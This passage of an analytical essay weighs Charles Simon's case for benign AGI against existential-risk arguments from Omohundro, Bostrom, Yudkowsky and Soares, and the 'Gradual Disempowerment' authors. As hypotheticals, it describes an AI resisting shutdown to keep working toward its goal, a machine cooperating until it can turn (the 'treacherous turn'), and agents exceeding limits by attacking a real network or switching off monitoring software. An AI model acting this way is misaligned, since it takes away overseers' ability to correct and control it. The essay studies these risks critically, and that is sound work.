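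Shortages could also turn people against the machines. Simon compared these people with the Luddites, English textile workers who sabotaged mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century and faced soldiers and hanging. The owners of AGIs would defend their machines just as fiercely, and would make them harder to destroy and control.

Protecting the environment is worthwhile anyway, but this advice fits badly with the argument about motives. If AGIs share almost no needs with people, it is hard to see why pollution or overpopulation should bother them. If these problems do bother them, AGIs and people have more to fight about than energy.

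Simon also recommends that the West develop AGI first. In HSToday, he argued that the best defence against a bad AGI is a good one, borrowing from nuclear deterrence and the American gun lobby. He called for a large effort on general intelligence, the kind of work his own company did, in place of narrow AI.

The evidence on whether good AI can stop bad AI is mixed. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defences. But Richard Horne, the agency's head, said AI was also helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

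### Tensions between the articles

In November 2022, Simon wrote in C4ISRNET that AGIs won't need money, power or territory and needn't care about their individual survival. A month later, in TechTalks, he wrote that they will care about their energy sources, the factories that reproduce them and their own progress. Both ideas appear in the 2019 article, so he had not changed his mind. They are partly compatible, because an AGI with good backups could be indifferent to losing one machine and still want power stations and factories for AGIs as a whole. But a civilisation that protects its energy supply and eliminates threats does care about its survival, and it needs some power and territory to survive.

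The contrast in tone is easier to explain. Simon called himself "quite optimistic" on the podcast, which is for software developers, and called a despot with an AGI "extremely dangerous" in C4ISRNET, which has a military readership. His optimism is mostly about the goals machines will have, and his alarm is about what people will do with the machines. In 2019 he had asked whether the risk comes from the AGI or the person when a person orders an AGI to do harm. His answer seems to be the person. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it would not make the victims any safer.

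Simon's call for benign goals is harder to reconcile with his call to race. A race leaves less time to choose and test goals, and an AGI that a country builds for military advantage looks more like a machine of conquest than an explorer. Simon could reply that a careful developer who comes second has no say over the first AGIs, which are the ones he fears most. But that reply holds only if the West can hurry without becoming careless, and if being first keeps the technology away from everyone else. The attackers who used open models in 2026 make the second condition look doubtful.

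Simon's claim that the dangerous period will be short creates a deeper problem. If later AGIs keep the goals their makers gave them, good goals protect people, but a despot's AGI stays dangerous however clever it becomes. If they choose their own goals instead, the despot soon loses control, but so does everyone who built an AGI with benign goals. In 2019 Simon wrote that "properly-programmed" AGIs would refuse destructive orders, a qualification that excludes the despot's AGI and that he dropped in C4ISRNET and TechTalks. On the podcast he relied on intelligence instead, suggesting that a clever enough machine will see that seizing wealth or power for its owner is a bad idea. If so, both difficulties disappear, but his only support for this is the argument that machines and people have little to fight about.

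## How was the case received, and how do existential-risk advocates answer it?

Reviewers mostly liked *Will Computers Revolt?*, but they judged it as an introduction to AI and hardly tested its claim that AGI can be benign. Existential-risk advocates seem not to have answered Simon by name. A search found no replies, but it did not cover the EA Forum, a discussion site where many of them write, or the main preprint archive. Their general arguments still apply to his case, and his own writings answer some of them.

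### Reviews of the book

Kirkus Reviews called the book "bold and rigorous", praised Simon's grasp of neuroscience and philosophy, and offered no criticism. BookLife, the part of Publishers Weekly that covers self-published books, called it a "welcome contribution" and thought it remarkably thorough for its length.

Foreword's Clarion service reviewed the book twice and gave it four stars out of five both times. According to a disclosure in each review, the publisher supplied free copies and "paid a small fee", with no guarantee of a good review. Kirkus lists the publisher as FutureAI, Simon's company. The stars are therefore weak evidence, but the reviewers' doubts deserve more weight because a publisher has no reason to pay for criticism.

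In her Clarion review of the second edition, Michelle Anne Schingler wrote that much of the book seems designed to calm people's fears. Simon promises a "developmental cushion", a period after AGIs overtake people when safety can still be presumed. Schingler found the book "less reassuring" about the later period, after the safety measures have evolved out of the machines. By then people will be "interesting" to AGIs at most, and the best hope is that the machines value human uniqueness but focus on their own future.

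Susan Waggoner, in the other Clarion review, reported that the book asks whether it would be immoral to disconnect a self-aware machine. The book argues that such machines should have basic rights if people want to coexist with them. That position is in tension with the off switch Simon hopes developers will build.

Nathan Albright, who received a free copy from the review site Reedsy Discovery, was more critical in Edge Induced Cohesion's *Book Review*. He recommended the book but complained that Simon extends present trends to infinity. This objection is weaker now because AI has kept improving quickly, though any trend can reach a limit. His more interesting complaint is that Simon describes computer counterparts of several parts of the brain but leaves out the limbic system, which Albright credits with the emotional ties between people, and between people and animals. He wrote that it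 would help prevent a revolt if machines felt some love for people. Simon argues that an AGI would lack motives for attacking people, but he gives few reasons why it would look after them.

Cocking, writing for Irish Tech News, liked large parts of the book but thought Simon had "dodged the bullet" on the title's question by addressing it only in the last two paragraphs. That seems too harsh, since Albright's summary lists one chapter on whether thinking machines are dangerous and another on whether they will revolt. But Simon answers that computers will revolt "in the sense that" they will become the dominant intelligence, which does avoid the question most readers have in mind.

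Thirteen Goodreads readers gave the book an average rating of about 4.1 out of 5. Several of the reviewers had free advance copies. One of them, Clare O'Beara, noted in April 2020 that Simon had left out a well-known thought experiment in which a computer told to collect stamps decides that everything made of carbon would be a good source of new stamps. Her remark comes closer to the central argument about extinction than anything in the professional reviews.

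These verdicts all concern the book. The response to Simon's talks and articles was friendly but thin. One host of the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning said he had always taken much the same view of superintelligence as Simon. He imagined the machines leaving people better off and returning every couple of hundred years to check on them. The hosts closed by calling the episode "probably my favorite podcast we've ever done". Neither asked how a developer would ensure an AGI had the goals Simon proposed.

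### Would an AGI really want so little?

The stamp collector illustrates an argument from *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) for the first conference in the series where Simon later spoke. He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to gather resources, protect itself and stop people from changing its goals, unless its designers take special care. Even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off.

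The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* under the name "instrumental convergence", arguing that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones. He also proposed the "orthogonality thesis", that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. That thesis conflicts with Simon's hope that a clever enough machine will recognise a harmful plan as a bad idea. On Bostrom's view, the machine will judge the plan by its own goals, which may have nothing to do with harm to people.

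Simon argued in his 2019 article that the urge to survive is biological, and that a computer would have it only if somebody explicitly programmed it in. But a machine could resist being shut down without being programmed to fear death. Suppose its only goal is to map the ocean floor, and it estimates a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 10% chance if its owner shuts it down. If it ranks plans by that chance alone, it will prefer any plan that keeps it running, unless resisting shutdown would itself lower the chance by more than 80 percentage points. Fortune reported a similar worry from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who compared building machines that are much smarter than people and have "their own preservation goals" to creating a competitor to humanity.

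Simon's point about backups answers part of this. If a copy of the ocean mapper will continue the same work, the chance of success stays at 90% and the machine has no reason to protect its hardware. Bostrom agreed that software which can easily copy itself need not value any particular body, but he thought it would still have reason to preserve its goals. In Simon's example of replacement, a developer retires an old design in favour of a new one, which may have different goals. A stored backup doesn't help the ocean mapper if nobody runs it.

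The market might eliminate designs that resist replacement, as Simon expected, but only if they resist openly. A machine that understood this would have a reason to cooperate until it no longer had to. Bostrom later called this possibility the "treacherous turn".

The disagreement about resources is similar. Simon would give AGIs the goal of gathering knowledge, which has no obvious end, since another telescope or data centre could always help. Even a goal with an end may not limit the resources an AGI uses. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that has to keep a cup on a table for a week. It might rearrange the solar system to cut the chance of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion.

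In *AGI and the Future of Humanity* (2021), Simon describes a much more modest future. He says thinking machines will reshape themselves rather than the planet, for instance by growing heat-resistant bodies to live in the desert. With no natural predators, they will not need large numbers and will settle on an optimal population. But a small population can still use a lot of resources. The 2019 article raises the possibility of a few thousand "colossus" machines, each with many mobile bodies, that run their own mines.

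The cup example proves less than it seems to because it assumes a machine whose only goal is to improve its odds of success, however slightly. A machine that stops when a result is good enough, or that counts harm to people as a cost, would leave the solar system alone. Instrumental convergence gives an AGI a reason to take resources, but other reasons can outweigh it. Whether they do depends on the machine's other goals, and therefore on how much control developers have over those goals.

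### Can developers choose an AGI's goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers have very little control over an AI system's aims. Engineers choose a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing a modern AI line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system's aims are. Many different aims would earn the same scores in training and lead to different behaviour only in new circumstances.

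Their main comparison is with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People instead evolved a liking for things that used to help them do that, such as sweet food and sex. They have since invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives, which provide the pleasure without the result evolution selected for.

Simon's premise that behaviour follows entirely from goals may be true of the goals a system ends up with, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that these will be the goals its programmers intended when they designed the rewards. Their objection is harder to dismiss because Simon, like them, explains human motives by what evolution happened to favour.

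His writings suggest three replies. One is that customers will insist on good behaviour. In Digital Trends' *Computers will soon outsmart us. Does that make an A.I. rebellion inevitable?*, Simon wrote that developers will have to make AGIs pleasant and agreeable in order to sell them. He expected AGIs to pass these traits on to the generations they design, as parents try to do with their children. But customers can judge only how a machine behaves, and a machine with the wrong goals may still behave well. Omohundro's argument gives Simon some support on inheritance, because a system that protects its goals would try to pass them on to its successors, though it would protect bad goals just as firmly.

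Simon could also reply that a programmer can label the items in his software's knowledge store and inspect the links between them, which is impossible with the numbers in a trained network. This is probably his best answer, and it would be a strong argument for his approach if that approach produced an AGI, but so far the most capable systems have come from training. If the store built its own links, somebody would also have to check all of them, because on Simon's theory an item labelled "human welfare" means only what its links make it mean.

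Simon's third reply is that machines would arrive gradually, so people could correct a badly chosen goal in the next one. In 2021 he conceded that goals may shift, but he thought a benign start "should get us past the riskiest time", the first few generations. Yudkowsky and Soares put the riskiest time later, when machines could win a conflict with humanity. People can test a method of control only on machines too weak to win, and it then has to work the first time on one strong enough to win. Gradual progress helps if the stronger machine fails in the same ways as the weaker ones, but not if the weaker ones behave well only because they are weak.

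### Is obedience enough?

Simon expects the first AGIs to do whatever their owners ask, but a machine can follow orders and still do harm. For example, a company might test an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers by itself, by telling it to break into a simulated network. If someone had connected the simulation to the internet by mistake, the agent might break into another company's real system. Even if it could have noticed that the target was real, it might carry on because its orders described a simulation. An agent asked to speed up a program might also switch off the monitoring software that was slowing the program down.

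Both agents are obedient in a sense, because they try to do what their owners asked, but neither stays within a limit that its owner took for granted. So an owner with decent motives can still do damage with an obedient machine, and Simon's focus on despots and terrorists tends to hide this danger. In 2019 he suggested a safeguard, arguing that an early thinking machine would have no direct connection to anything it could use to do harm. In the first example, one wrong connection removes that safeguard.

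Simon predicted that robots would cause some injuries, that these would get a lot of publicity, and that robots would probably still be safer than people. Mistakes like these two would fit that prediction and wouldn't require an agent to have lasting goals of its own. Developers might also be able to correct them. An AGI might better understand what its owner meant, or it might be better at getting around its limits.

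### Is a slow handover safe?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future even if no machine rebelled. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose that reason to serve people, and competition puts any company or country that keeps people in charge for their own sake at a disadvantage. Losing influence in one area also makes people more likely to lose it in others. A population with no economic power, for instance, has less influence over its government. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe.

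Simon's "peaceful coexistence" scenario, in which people come to rely on the machines' advice, follows much the same course. He adds that the public "won't mind because they will probably not know". He asks what will become of money when machines have taken every job, but leaves the question to economists. Kulveit and colleagues start from roughly that question.

Even Simon's reassurances can support the existential-risk advocates' case. He wrote that machines would never enslave people, because people could do nothing for them that the machines couldn't do better and more cheaply. That is a good reason not to expect slavery, but it also means people would have nothing to bargain with. He expected AGIs to see a stable, peaceful human population as in their own interest, yet he also wrote that they "won't need us". If so, it is unclear what that interest would be.

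Simon's best reply is that people have already lost this kind of control. They can switch off a single machine, but switching off technology as a whole would bring down civilisation, so he called human dominance over it largely a matter of words. He compared people and technology to leaf-cutter ants and the fungus they farm. People call the ants the farmers, but neither species would flourish without the other. The comparison fits the present, when power stations and computer networks stop without the people who run them, but not the future Simon describes, in which people still depend on machines that can do without them.

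Kulveit and colleagues may overstate how far decent treatment depends on usefulness. Governments support pensioners who will never work again, and Norway stayed democratic after oil made it rich. But pensioners vote, and Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, which suggests that people would need to secure their rights before they lose their economic importance. Simon's advice to prepare early is compatible with that, but it is mostly about the machines' goals and the environment, with very little about political power.

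The two sides also value the outcome differently. Simon thinks people could find "enjoyment and fulfillment" in the comfortable lives he foresees. Arguments about probabilities can't settle whether that future is good, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the comfort would last, since nobody in such a world would have the power to insist on it.

### Should the West hurry or stop?

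Simon wants the West to build AGI first, while many people who fear extinction want nobody to build it yet. In Digital Trends he wrote that he expected groups such as the Future of Life Institute to be "vocal and effective" in steering AGI towards safety. The institute has made some of the best-known calls to stop, including a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. Early signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*).

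The institute's president, Max Tegmark (2024), later responded to a recommendation from a commission that advises Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. He replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race" and called the proposal a threat to American national security. His colleague Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, argued against building AGI on the present path and in favour of AI that remains a tool. Simon, by contrast, wanted researchers to move from narrow AI to general intelligence.

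Simon had answered the case for a ban in an August 2020 article for INFORMS, arguing that outlawing AGI would move the work to countries and organisations that ignored the law. He thought a free-for-all would be no better, because it would let malicious people use the technology. He concluded that only "an open development process" could deliver the benefits without the risks. This openness is hard to reconcile with his later wish for the West to be first, since rivals can copy whatever developers publish.

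Simon's objection works best against a ban by one country. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban, with governments monitoring the advanced chips that large training runs need. Few companies can make these chips, so monitoring them is more practical than policing software, although rival powers would still have to trust each other's inspections. If Simon is right that an AGI could run on a desktop computer, the plan has a serious weakness, because inspectors can watch data centres but not every desktop. The same estimate also undermines his own plan, since being first would give the West only a short lead. After that, anyone who learned what code to write could have an AGI too.

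He would then have to rely on good AGIs to hold back bad ones. dw2blog, the blog of the futurist David Wood, treats as naive the similar hope that rival owners of powerful AI will keep one another in check. The owners could have good reason to fear attack by one another, even if AGI produced enough for everybody. Simon took nuclear deterrence as a model. It has so far prevented a war between the major powers, but it has involved only a handful of governments. It would be a much less reassuring model if AGI could run on a desktop computer, because many more people could have it.
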